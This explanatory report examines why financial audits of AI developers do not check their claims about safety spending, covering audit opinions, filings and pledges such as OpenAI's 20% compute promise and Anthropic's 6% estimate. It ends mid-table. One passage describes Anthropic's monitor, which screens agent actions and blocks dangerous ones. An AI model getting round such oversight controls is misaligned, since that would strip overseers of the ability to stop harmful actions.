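# Why financial audits do not verify AI companies' claims about safety spending

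## What is a statutory audit, and which AI developers have one?

A statutory audit is a financial audit that company law or securities law requires. In a financial audit, an accountant who is independent of the company examines its financial statements, which are the balance sheet, the income statement, the cash flow statement, the statement of equity and the notes to them. The auditor then signs a report of a few pages. Its core is an opinion, a sentence or two long, on whether the statements give a fair picture of the company's finances.

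Several companies that develop advanced AI systems have also published figures for the money, staff or share of computing power they devote to AI safety, meaning work to keep their systems from causing serious harm. These figures appear in the same news stories as revenues and losses that an accounting firm has audited, so a reader may well assume that the firm has checked them too. Whether it has depends on what an auditor agrees to do, which developers have an auditor, and how much of the result outsiders can read.

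### The audit opinion

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) recently used the standard wording in its audit report on SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that took over Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026. The report appears in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Companies file Form S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before they sell shares to the public. In PwC's opinion, the financial statements "present fairly, in all material respects" SpaceX's financial position at the end of 2024 and 2025, and its results and cash flows for the three years to December 2025, under US generally accepted accounting principles.

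"Present fairly" is a judgement on the statements taken together. European auditors use "true and fair view" to mean much the same. Deloitte Ireland used that phrase in its July 2025 report on an Irish subsidiary of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* reproduce the report. "In all material respects" allows for errors too small to matter. Deloitte counts a misstatement as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the statements.

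Auditors judge a company's financial statements against a set of accounting principles. The American set, US GAAP, is written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board and specifies what the statements must include and how to measure it. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair under those rules, so the opinion doesn't cover a figure that the company publishes elsewhere and that the rules don't require.

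PwC planned its audit to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Deloitte explains that this is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee, so a properly done audit can still miss a material misstatement. One reason is sampling. PwC examined evidence about the amounts "on a test basis", which means it checked selected transactions and balances rather than tracing every entry to an invoice or bank record. It also assessed the company's choice of accounting methods and management's larger estimates, for which there may be no single right answer.

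SpaceX received a clean opinion from its auditor, PwC. An auditor who disagrees with part of the accounts, or cannot get the evidence for part of them, gives a qualified opinion, meaning that the statements are fair except for that matter. If the problem affects the accounts as a whole, the auditor gives an adverse opinion or declines to give one. Extra paragraphs in a report do not necessarily mean there is a problem. PwC's report has one on a change in how SpaceX accounts for digital assets and another on its transactions with related parties, and neither changes the opinion.

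### Who prepares the accounts, who audits them and who pays

The company writes its own financial statements. PwC notes in the SpaceX report that management is responsible for them and that PwC's job is to express an opinion on them. In Ireland and the United Kingdom, the directors must prepare the statements. An auditor who finds an error asks the company to correct it. The auditor cannot rewrite the accounts, and its main sanction is to give a less favorable opinion.

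In a company listed in the United States, the board's audit committee chooses the auditor, agrees the fee and oversees the work. Congress gave the committee that job in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Shareholders usually get a vote to ratify the choice, but at the newest AI listings that vote will carry little weight. SpaceX told investors that Musk would be able to control the outcome of matters that need shareholder approval. Similarly, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by Anthropic's co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Under British and Irish law, the shareholders themselves normally appoint the auditor, who addresses the report to them. In its report on OpenAI Ireland, Deloitte accepts no responsibility to anyone but the company and its members.

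Companies everywhere pay for their own audits, so each auditor reports on its own client. Regulators try to limit this conflict of interest with independence rules, which, among other things, forbid an audit firm to own shares in a client or keep its books. PwC has audited SpaceX since 2012. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that in May 2026 SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owns no SpaceX stock, asked the SEC to make sure PwC remains independent. The request is not evidence that PwC has broken a rule.

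Two separate rulebooks are at work in any audit, and they are easy to confuse. Accounting standards such as US GAAP tell the company how to draw up the statements. Auditing standards tell the auditor how to examine them: how to assess risks, how much evidence to gather, what to put in the report. Three bodies write most of the auditing standards that apply to AI developers:

- The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues the International Standards on Auditing. These have no legal force of their own, but well over a hundred countries have adopted them or adapted them. Deloitte audited OpenAI Ireland under the Irish version.
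- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), another creation of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, sets the standards for audits of companies that sell securities to the US public. It also inspects the firms that do those audits. PwC applied its standards at SpaceX.
- The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a professional body, writes the standards for audits of private US companies and most nonprofits.

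A company preparing to list in the United States moves from the AICPA's auditing rules to the PCAOB's. The accounts in its Form S-1 must be audited under PCAOB standards, so its auditor may have to go back over years it has already audited.

### Where the legal duty comes from

"Statutory audit" is a term of European and British company law. The European Union's 2006 directive on statutory audits and the UK's Companies Act of the same year both tie the audit to a company's legal form. A limited company above a certain size must have its yearly accounts audited, even if it has never sold shares to the public. It must also file accounts on a public register in return for limited liability. Small companies are exempt from the audit, though generally not if they belong to a large group. OpenAI Ireland qualifies as small under the Irish Companies Act and used the simplified accounting rules for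 small companies, but Deloitte still carried out a full audit, presumably because the company belongs to a large group.

The United States has no general equivalent of the statutory audit. States set company law, and Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, does not require corporations to have their accounts audited. The duty comes mainly from federal securities law. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company that offers shares to the public to include audited accounts in its registration statement. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires listed companies to publish audited accounts every year. It also covers some unlisted companies, chiefly those with more than 2,000 registered holders of one class of shares.

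A private American company outside those rules may therefore have no legal duty to be audited, however large it is. Most big ones are audited anyway, because banks and venture investors require it in their loan and investment agreements. These companies have no duty to publish the results, and the reports go to those with a contractual right to see them.

When an AI developer has offices in several countries, what it publishes can therefore differ from one to the next. The parent in San Francisco may publish nothing while a small subsidiary in Dublin or London files accounts on a public register.

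### Anthropic

Anthropic was in that position until the autumn of 2026. Its UK company has existed since January 2023 and must file accounts every year, according to *Company Overview for ANTHROPIC LIMITED* on Companies House, the British company register. Readers could learn something about the London office from those filings, but they couldn't work out the finances of the whole group. The office grew from six employees to 43 during 2024, and its staff costs rose from £3.6 million to £24 million, according to City AM's *Anthropic*.

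This changed in stages as the parent went public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement, which let officials study its accounts months before investors could. The public version followed on 26 October. By 17 November, when the company filed Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Nasdaq had approved the listing, and trading began on 19 November. The cover of each version carries a standard warning that no regulator has ruled on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus. SEC staff read and comment on the filing, but they do not audit it.

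Anthropic changed its accounting firm. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits to the October filing and found a letter from the former auditor and two auditor consents, as well as a note in the prospectus on the change of accountant. An auditor signs a consent to let a company reprint its report, so the two consents suggest that two firms audited different years. As a safeguard, a company that has replaced its auditor must disclose any disagreement with the old firm over accounting, and the old firm must state in a letter to the SEC whether it agrees with the company's account.

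Anthropic's most recent accounts, for the nine months to 30 September 2026, are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. This is normal, since US law requires an audit only of annual accounts, but it means that the third-quarter revenue and operating loss that made headlines before the listing are unaudited. Anthropic's first audited figures for 2026 are due in its annual report in early 2027.

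### xAI, Google DeepMind and other labs inside larger groups

Several leading AI laboratories are divisions or subsidiaries of much larger companies. A company with subsidiaries publishes consolidated accounts, which treat the parent and everything it controls as one business and exclude transactions between them. The auditor gives an opinion on the consolidated accounts as a whole, with no separate opinion on the laboratory.

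xAI is the newest case. SpaceX listed in June 2026 in an offering of record size, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026) recalls. The unit that PwC audited is "Space Exploration Technologies Corp. and its subsidiaries". SpaceX completed its merger with xAI only on 2 February 2026, after the end of the last audited year, and yet xAI's results are in the audited accounts for earlier years. The explanation lies in an accounting rule. Musk controlled both companies before the merger, and under US GAAP a company that combines with another under the same control restates its past accounts as though the two had been together already. The same goes for the social network X, which xAI had bought in 2025. PwC signed its report on 30 March 2026 and gave a later date, 7 May, for the effects of this reorganisation.

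The restated accounts combine xAI's figures with those of the rest of SpaceX. Research and development is a single line of $8.6 billion for 2025, covering rockets, satellites and AI models. The notes report the AI business as a separate segment, which lost $6.4 billion in 2025 according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The audit opinion covers the segment figures in the notes, but only as part of the accounts as a whole.

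Auditors of listed US companies must also describe the hardest judgements they faced, known as critical audit matters. PwC reported one at SpaceX, concerning revenue from long-term launch and satellite contracts, where the company has to estimate how much a contract will cost to finish. The most detailed passage of the auditor's report is therefore about rockets and satellites. The accounts would also reveal little about what happens inside xAI. Bloomberg Government reports that SpaceX's amended filing of 3 June did not disclose that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, and consolidated accounts are not designed to record such departures.

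Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, whose auditor is Ernst & Young. Alphabet does not report DeepMind as a separate segment. Its annual report places the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", together with items such as philanthropy and some legal settlements. DeepMind began as a London company that still files accounts at Companies House, but these give only a limited view of the laboratory. The British company earns its revenue by selling research services to other parts of Alphabet, and many of the laboratory's staff have worked for other companies in the group since Google merged its American AI team into DeepMind in 2023.

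Meta, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models within the parent company or its ordinary subsidiaries. Each publishes an audited annual report for the whole group. These reports combine AI development with the groups' other businesses, such as advertising, office software and parcel delivery. Ernst & Young audits Meta and Amazon, and Deloitte & Touche audits Microsoft.

### OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation

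OpenAI is still private and has not named its group auditor. It declined to comment when the Financial Times asked in November 2025, but a person close to the company told the newspaper that it had "an industry standard audit with one of the Big Four firms", meaning Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG or PwC (summarised in Slashdot's *Who is OpenAI's Auditor?*). This claim came from one anonymous source, but a later leak supports at least the existence of an audit. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron published figures for 2024 and 2025 from audited financial documents that had leaked to him and that the Financial Times had verified, but he did not name the auditor. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*, also describes the documents as audited. If OpenAI lists in the United States, it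 will have to publish the auditor's report, which will name the firm.

The only public audit report on an OpenAI company is Deloitte's report on the Irish subsidiary. It does not show that Deloitte audits the group, since a subsidiary can have a different auditor from its parent, and the accounts cover only what the notes call the "stand-alone activity" of the Irish company. Much of the subsidiary's income comes from the parent under a cost-plus arrangement, in which OpenAI reimburses its costs and adds a margin. Deloitte audited the subsidiary's balance sheet, income statement and statement of changes in equity, but Irish law lets a small company file abridged accounts, and OpenAI Ireland published only the balance sheet and notes. These show that it had net assets of €441,963 at the end of 2024, but not how much it spent that year or on what.

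The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI's structure, must publish a yearly tax return, Form 990, which includes a breakdown of its spending by purpose. The latest return as of November 2025 lists a small San Francisco firm, Fontanello, Duffield & Otake, as paid preparer, meaning that it filled in the tax return. Some people online mistook the firm for the auditor of OpenAI, a company worth $500 billion. According to the same form, an independent accountant had audited the financial statements, but the form does not name that accountant.

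The law may not have required even this audit. California requires charities with gross revenue of $2 million or more in a year to have one. OpenAI's nonprofit arm reported gross receipts of $691,271 in its Form 990 for 2024, so that rule alone would not have applied. The return also reflects little of OpenAI's business, which had revenue of $3.7 billion that year, by Zitron's figures.

### Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek

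Mistral, the best-known European developer, is a private French company, and its position is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's. French law requires a company to appoint a statutory auditor (*commissaire aux comptes*) once it exceeds two of three thresholds for assets, turnover and staff, and Mistral is far above them. It must also file accounts with the commercial registry, although French law lets companies below certain sizes keep some or all of theirs confidential.

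Chinese company law requires companies to prepare audited accounts every year, but private developers such as DeepSeek do not have to publish them. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong and therefore publishes an annual report with accounts audited by PwC's Hong Kong firm. As with Alphabet, the audit opinion covers the whole group, whose business is mostly online shopping, delivery and cloud computing.

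The position in early December 2026 is as follows.

| Developer | Unit that the auditor examines | Auditor | Accounts open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic and its subsidiaries | Changed before the listing; two auditor consents in the S-1 | Audited annual accounts in the S-1; separate UK company accounts |
| xAI | The whole SpaceX group | PwC | SpaceX's audited accounts, with AI as one segment |
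| Google DeepMind | The whole Alphabet group | Ernst & Young | Alphabet's annual report; separate UK company accounts |
| Meta | The whole group | Ernst & Young | Annual report |
| Microsoft | The whole group | Deloitte & Touche | Annual report |
| Amazon | The whole group | Ernst & Young | Annual report |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI group; the Irish company separately | Group auditor undisclosed; Deloitte Ireland for the Irish company | Leaked group figures for 2024 and 2025; abridged Irish accounts |
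| OpenAI Foundation | The nonprofit | Undisclosed | Form 990 tax return |
| Mistral | The French company | A statutory auditor under French law | Filings with the French registry, subject to confidentiality rules |
| Alibaba | The whole group | PwC | Annual report |

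## What have AI developers claimed about their safety spending?

AI developers have described their safety effort in terms of computing power, people and dollars, and sometimes without numbers, mostly in blog posts. Few of the safety figures they publish resemble entries in financial accounts. Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Companies often measure its use in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour.

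The claims are of five kinds:

- A pledge about the future. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling very capable AI.
- A measured share of compute. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety research had taken about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July.
- A count of staff. In September 2021 Facebook, which is now Meta, said that 40,000 people there worked on safety and security.
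- A sum of money. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on the safety of superhuman AI.
- A general statement of priority. On the cover of its Form S-1 of 26 October 2026, Anthropic describes its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility.

What can be checked depends on the kind of claim. Anthropic's 6% figure was already either right or wrong when it was published. When OpenAI made its pledge, anyone checking it could ask only whether the company meant it, because it would take years to see whether the company kept the pledge. A commitment to safety that names no amount is hard to contradict.

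### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under human control. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later in the post, it pledged the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

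The words "secured to date" mean that the 20% applies to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI didn't publish that amount or explain "secured", which could cover chips on order as well as chips already running. A fixed amount also becomes a smaller share of a company's compute as the company grows. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, a fifth of the July 2023 amount would have equaled 10% of its compute a year later and 1.25% after four years.

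OpenAI's promise was just as vague about timing. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody set clear metrics for calculating the amount. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, a quarter as much. The promise could even have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the promised compute in the fourth.

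OpenAI's post also left unclear who would receive the compute. It called the new team the company's "chief basic research bet" but said many other teams were expected to contribute, so OpenAI could argue that compute those teams used on the same problem counted. OpenAI could not easily count everything it called safety, because the post describes the new team's work as additional to existing efforts on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

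Descriptions of the pledge differed on what the 20% was a share of. The Decoder reported it narrowly, as 20% of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which leaves it unclear whether later purchases count. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", without specifying a date. Leike himself dropped the qualifier in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Someone who read only these shorter versions would have expected far more than the original wording promised.

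The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the group and moved its remaining staff of about 25 to other work. A few days later Kahn, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured as of July 2023. It got a much smaller allocation from the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but Kahn's sources said OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down this team's requests.

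All of these people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. But Leike had said much the same under his own name after resigning, when he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of the sources said the trouble got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but one said it had been there from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

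This is good evidence that the team was short of compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. Only ten months of the four years had passed, and a plan to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year would have looked much the same at that point. Other teams may also have used compute on the problem. After disbanding the team, OpenAI could no longer give it the promised compute, but could still have used that compute elsewhere. Checking whether OpenAI kept the pledge would require the company's usage records and an agreed way to count compute, and OpenAI has published neither.

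OpenAI has since changed the terms of its commitment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike's criticism with a long post about testing and security, but the passages Kahn quotes from it give no figure for compute. That summer, a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the 20% commitment. On 1 August 2024, Altman wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This promise was larger because it was no longer based on the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. But it was also much easier to meet, because it covered safety in general rather than superintelligence alignment, so work on current products could count. OpenAI does not appear to have published the share it used under either version. The original four-year period ends in July 2027.

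### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Anthropic's figure describes a past week, so it avoids the largest difficulty with OpenAI's pledge. It comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. In the post, Anthropic proposes that developers measure how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its compute. One reason it gives for the last measure is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

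According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's post, about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research. For the part of that research and development that AI carries out, Anthropic put the safety share at about 12%.

Both percentages can be right, because they have different denominators. If the AI-performed work is part of the total, its safety compute cannot exceed the safety compute for all research and development. The AI-performed work can therefore use no more than about half of all research and development compute, since 12% of its compute is at most 6% of the total. Neither denominator includes the compute that Anthropic uses to serve customers. If research and development took half of the company's compute, for example, the 6% would be 3% of the company's total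 compute.

Anthropic described its estimate of the numerator as conservative. IT之家 gives two reasons: the estimate did not count work that improved both a model's safety and its abilities as safety research, and it left out separate compute for safety classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material.

The rule on mixed work may greatly affect the reported safety share. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. If a company uses 100 units of research compute, with 6 going to pure safety research and 10 to mixed work, its safety share is 6% under Anthropic's rule and 16% if all the mixed work counts. IT之家's report does not give Anthropic's actual amount of mixed work, so readers cannot tell from the published percentages how conservative the estimate is.

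The report also leaves unclear who sorted the jobs and what records they used. It does describe the method behind a separate estimate in the same post, that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. To make that estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents and grouped them into a tree of 542 items. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. The company may have sorted its compute differently, since a percentage of GPU-hours is a different measurement from a percentage of tasks.

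Anthropic's oversight of its own agents shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as safety research. The company runs a system that checks what its agents are about to do and can block dangerous actions. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the system had stopped about 0.002% of them. Most people would call this safety work, but it is an operating control and arguably not research, so a company could reasonably include its compute in safety research or leave it out.

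Outside researchers who have tried to draw the line between safety and capabilities work agree that it is blurred. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for use in laws or voluntary limits on AI development. They think no classification can perfectly track which activities end up making models more capable, so they prefer to err toward labeling doubtful work "capabilities", partly because companies would have a motive to relabel their projects. Anthropic's treatment of mixed work leans the same way, which lowers the company's own safety figure and makes exaggeration less of a concern.

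This kind of calculation also needs detailed records. Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company keep a database of all the compute it uses. Each entry would list a workload's GPU-hours and details such as its type, user, chips and model. The company would then sort the entries into capabilities and other work and publish the totals. Sorting the entries would still require judgement, even though the GPU-hours are measured.

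The window covers only eight days, counting both end dates, or about 2% of a year, and the safety share in any given week depends heavily on what else the company is running. For example, suppose a developer uses 6 units of compute on safety research and 94 on other research. If it starts a large training run that doubles the other research to 188, its safety share falls from 6% to about 3%, although the safety researchers have no less compute. A single week also can't show a trend. Anthropic called its numbers a snapshot and said it would expect them to shift if developers coordinated to slow down.

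According to IT之家, the company called the three measures prototypes and said that comparing laboratories would require a common method and independent verification. It also warned against reading the compute share as a measure of total safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A researcher who spends a month examining one model's behavior may use very little compute but cost the company a good deal in salary, so 6% of compute does not imply 6% of staff or spending. IT之家's report gives no margin of error for the estimate.

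No outsider appears to have published a check of the 6%. Anthropic said it planned to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like this one. One of them, the nonprofit METR, has since published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research but does not examine the safety share.

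### Staff, money and statements of priority

No other large developer seems to have published a measurement of the share of its compute that goes to safety. The closest figures from Google DeepMind are for staff growth. In August 2024, members of its AGI safety and alignment team, who work on severe risks from advanced AI, wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, that the team had grown by 39% in the previous year and by 37% so far that year. The team had therefore nearly doubled, but the growth rates came without a headcount. They fit a team that grew from 10 people to 19 about as well as one that grew from 100 to 190. The team also did only part of the laboratory's safety work.

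Meta's figures are much larger, but they cover the safety of its social networks, which includes removing illegal posts, fake accounts and harassment. When it reported the 40,000 staff in 2021, Facebook also said it had invested more than $13 billion in safety and security since 2016. Some of that work uses AI, but it has little to do with keeping advanced AI systems under control, so the $13 billion is not comparable to Anthropic's 6%. Meta does not appear to have published a figure for the safety of its AI models, and xAI appears to have published no safety spending figure at all.

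OpenAI's $10 million in grants is a clearer case, because the money was for technical research on the safety of superhuman AI. But the grants were for outside researchers and were announced in advance, so the figure doesn't show what OpenAI spent on its own safety staff. People may also disagree about what counts as safety spending. When Anthropic announced a donation to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation, it argued that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims. Some people would count such a donation as safety spending, and others would call it lobbying.

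The most common claims are general statements that safety is a priority, and these are also the least specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. These sacrifices may have been large, but the passage gives no amounts, and without them outsiders cannot tell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. The two accounts are compatible, since a company may make sacrifices and prefer not to dwell on them when it sells shares.

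Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the company's yearly assessment of its progress toward its charter. One of its five parts deals with the technical problems of AI safety. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, promises the public "an honest accounting of our work", using "accounting" in its everyday rather than its financial sense. A commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, follows the company's self-assessment.

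### Whether any of the figures come from audited accounts

The table sets out the main claims. "None known" means that no outsider appears to have published a check.

| Claim | Unit | Period | Where the developer published it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% for superintelligence alignment | Share of compute secured by July 2023 | Four years from July 2023 | Company website | No check of records; anonymous sources told Kahn that the team got far less |
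| OpenAI: at least 20% for safety across the company | Share of computing resources | Not stated in Altman's post | Altman's account on X | None known |
| Anthropic: about 6% for safety research | Share of research and development compute | 13–20 July 2026 | Company website | None known |
| Google DeepMind: safety team grew by 39%, then 37% | Growth in staff | 2023 and part of 2024 | Alignment Forum | None known |
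| Meta: 40,000 people on platform safety | People | September 2021 | Company website | None known |
| Meta: more than $13 billion on platform safety | US dollars | 2016 to 2021 | Company website | None known |
| OpenAI: $10 million in research grants | US dollars | Announced December 2023 | Company website | None known |
| Anthropic: commitment to AI safety | None | None | Cover of Form S-1 | SEC staff review the filing but do not vouch for it |
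| Amodei: revenue given up for the mission | None | Since Anthropic's founding | Amodei's website | None known |

Only two of these nine claims are in dollars, and they are the most likely to be connected to audited accounts. Meta's published income statement divides its costs into cost of revenue, research and development, marketing and sales, and general and administrative expenses, with no separate heading for safety. The $13 billion would have to come from several of these categories over about five years, and Meta has not published its method for calculating the total. OpenAI's grants are more directly connected to its accounts, because each grant it pays becomes an expense. But the $10 million was an announced budget, and an auditor's opinion on a whole year's expenses would not confirm how much of it OpenAI paid out.

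Claims stated as percentages are harder to compare with a company's accounts. Converting Anthropic's 6% into money would require knowing what its research and development compute cost in that week and assuming that a GPU-hour of safety research costs the same as any other. That assumption is doubtful because older and newer chips differ in price. A company's accounts may also not list the cost of research and development compute separately. SpaceX's accounts, for example, have a single line for all research and development.

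The most plausible place to find an audited safety figure is in the notes to the accounts in Anthropic's registration statement, because no other developer has both made safety so central to its identity and opened its full accounts to the public so recently. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the document include Anthropic's cash and its roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, but no safety spending figure. This is only weak evidence that the filing doesn't contain one, because the filing is long and a small item in the notes might not make anyone's top ten. Still, no developer appears to have traced a published safety figure to an audited account, and most of the published figures are in units that financial statements do not use.

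## What do the auditors of an AI developer examine?

An auditor starts with a figure in the financial statements, such as the year's revenue, and looks for the contracts, invoices, bank records and calculations that should support it. A percentage published only on the company's website is not in those statements, so the auditor would not start from it. It could still come up during the audit, because the records behind a large expense often contain many details of how the company used the money.

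Anthropic is a good example because its accounts are now public. The auditor learns how the business works, identifies the accounts where a material error is likely, tests the company's controls and transactions, evaluates its estimates and forms an opinion. These stages overlap, and the auditor may return to an earlier one after finding something unexpected late in the audit.

### Understanding the business

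The auditor reads the main contracts and the minutes of board meetings, interviews managers, and finds out how the company pays them, since a manager whose bonus depends on revenue has a reason to overstate it. A firm that replaces another auditor also questions its predecessor and checks the opening balances. Anthropic changed auditors before its listing, so its new auditor will have had to do this.

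An auditor is more likely to read about safety at this stage than at any other. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to extra precautions as its models become more capable. Rijo reports that the company warned in its amended filing of 2 November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that the company is also considering human approval for some research tasks that its models now carry out automatically.

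Precautions like these could slow research or delay a product while costs continue. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the filing, reports that Anthropic must pay for most of the computing power it has ordered, even if it goes unused. An auditor could reasonably ask how the company would cope with a delay. That question is about future revenue and unavoidable costs, and the amount Anthropic spends on safety research would do little to answer it.

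### Where a material error is likely

Auditors do not publish their plans. Judging by the size and difficulty of the figures in Anthropic's filing, its auditors will probably work mostly on revenue, compute costs, long-term commitments, convertible notes and share-based pay.

Anthropic reported revenue of $16,956 million for the third quarter of 2026, up from $11,555 million in the previous quarter and $1,382 million in the same quarter of 2025. Under US auditing standards, the auditor should presume a risk of fraud in revenue, and growth this fast is another reason for care. One difficult choice is whether to report sales gross or net. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, identified this as an open question before the filing appeared. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic might report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or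 $80 of revenue. The profit is the same, but the first method makes revenue 25% higher.

Compute is the largest running cost. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company's revenue for the half was $16.286 billion and its operating loss was $693 million, so its operating costs must have been about $17 billion, with compute and infrastructure making up a little over half. In the third quarter, it had $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments alone. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports the company's statement that such compute costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals.

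Anthropic's commitments are far larger than its costs in any year. Its purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The purchase commitments alone had reached about $314 billion by the third quarter, according to Deutscher, up from $55 billion at the end of 2025. Much of the $895.4 billion is probably not yet an expense or a debt on the balance sheet. A company generally records a lease on the balance sheet once it can use the equipment, and discloses a large purchase commitment in the notes until the supplier delivers. The auditor has to read the big contracts to see which treatment applies, and look for contracts the company has failed to list. The commitments also change quickly. Anthropic's stated commitment to Google's cloud rose by $6.8 billion in the week between its first two public filings.

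Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but its operating loss, the loss from running the business, was only $567 million. Nolan attributes most of the net loss to the rising value of the company's convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and a company that carries the notes at their current value records the increase as a loss. A $1 billion note that converts into shares now worth $3 billion could produce a loss of about $2 billion without any cash leaving the company. According to EconoTimes, revaluations of convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.388 billion, or about 90%, of Anthropic's net loss in the first half of the year.

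Share-based pay means shares, or rights to shares, that employees receive as part of their pay. News reports on the amended filing do not give the amount, but it can be roughly estimated. Deutscher puts adjusted operating income for the third quarter, which excludes share-based pay and charitable contributions, at $2.5 billion. Adding the $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations back to the $567 million operating loss gives a profit of about $1.4 billion. If there were no other adjustments, share-based pay accounts for the remaining $1.1 billion.

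Safety research costs money in at least two of these areas, since it uses compute and employs people who receive shares. In both, Anthropic's safety spending is mixed in with its other spending.

### What the auditor tests about each figure

When managers publish accounts, they implicitly make several claims about each figure, for example that the sales took place and that no debts are missing. Auditors call these claims assertions and choose tests to suit each one. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, groups them under five headings: existence or occurrence, completeness, valuation or allocation, rights and obligations, and presentation and disclosure. Auditors may use a different list if it covers the possible errors well enough, and many prefer a more detailed one based on the international standards. The table gives the main assertions from that more detailed list.

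| Assertion | What the auditor wants to know | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
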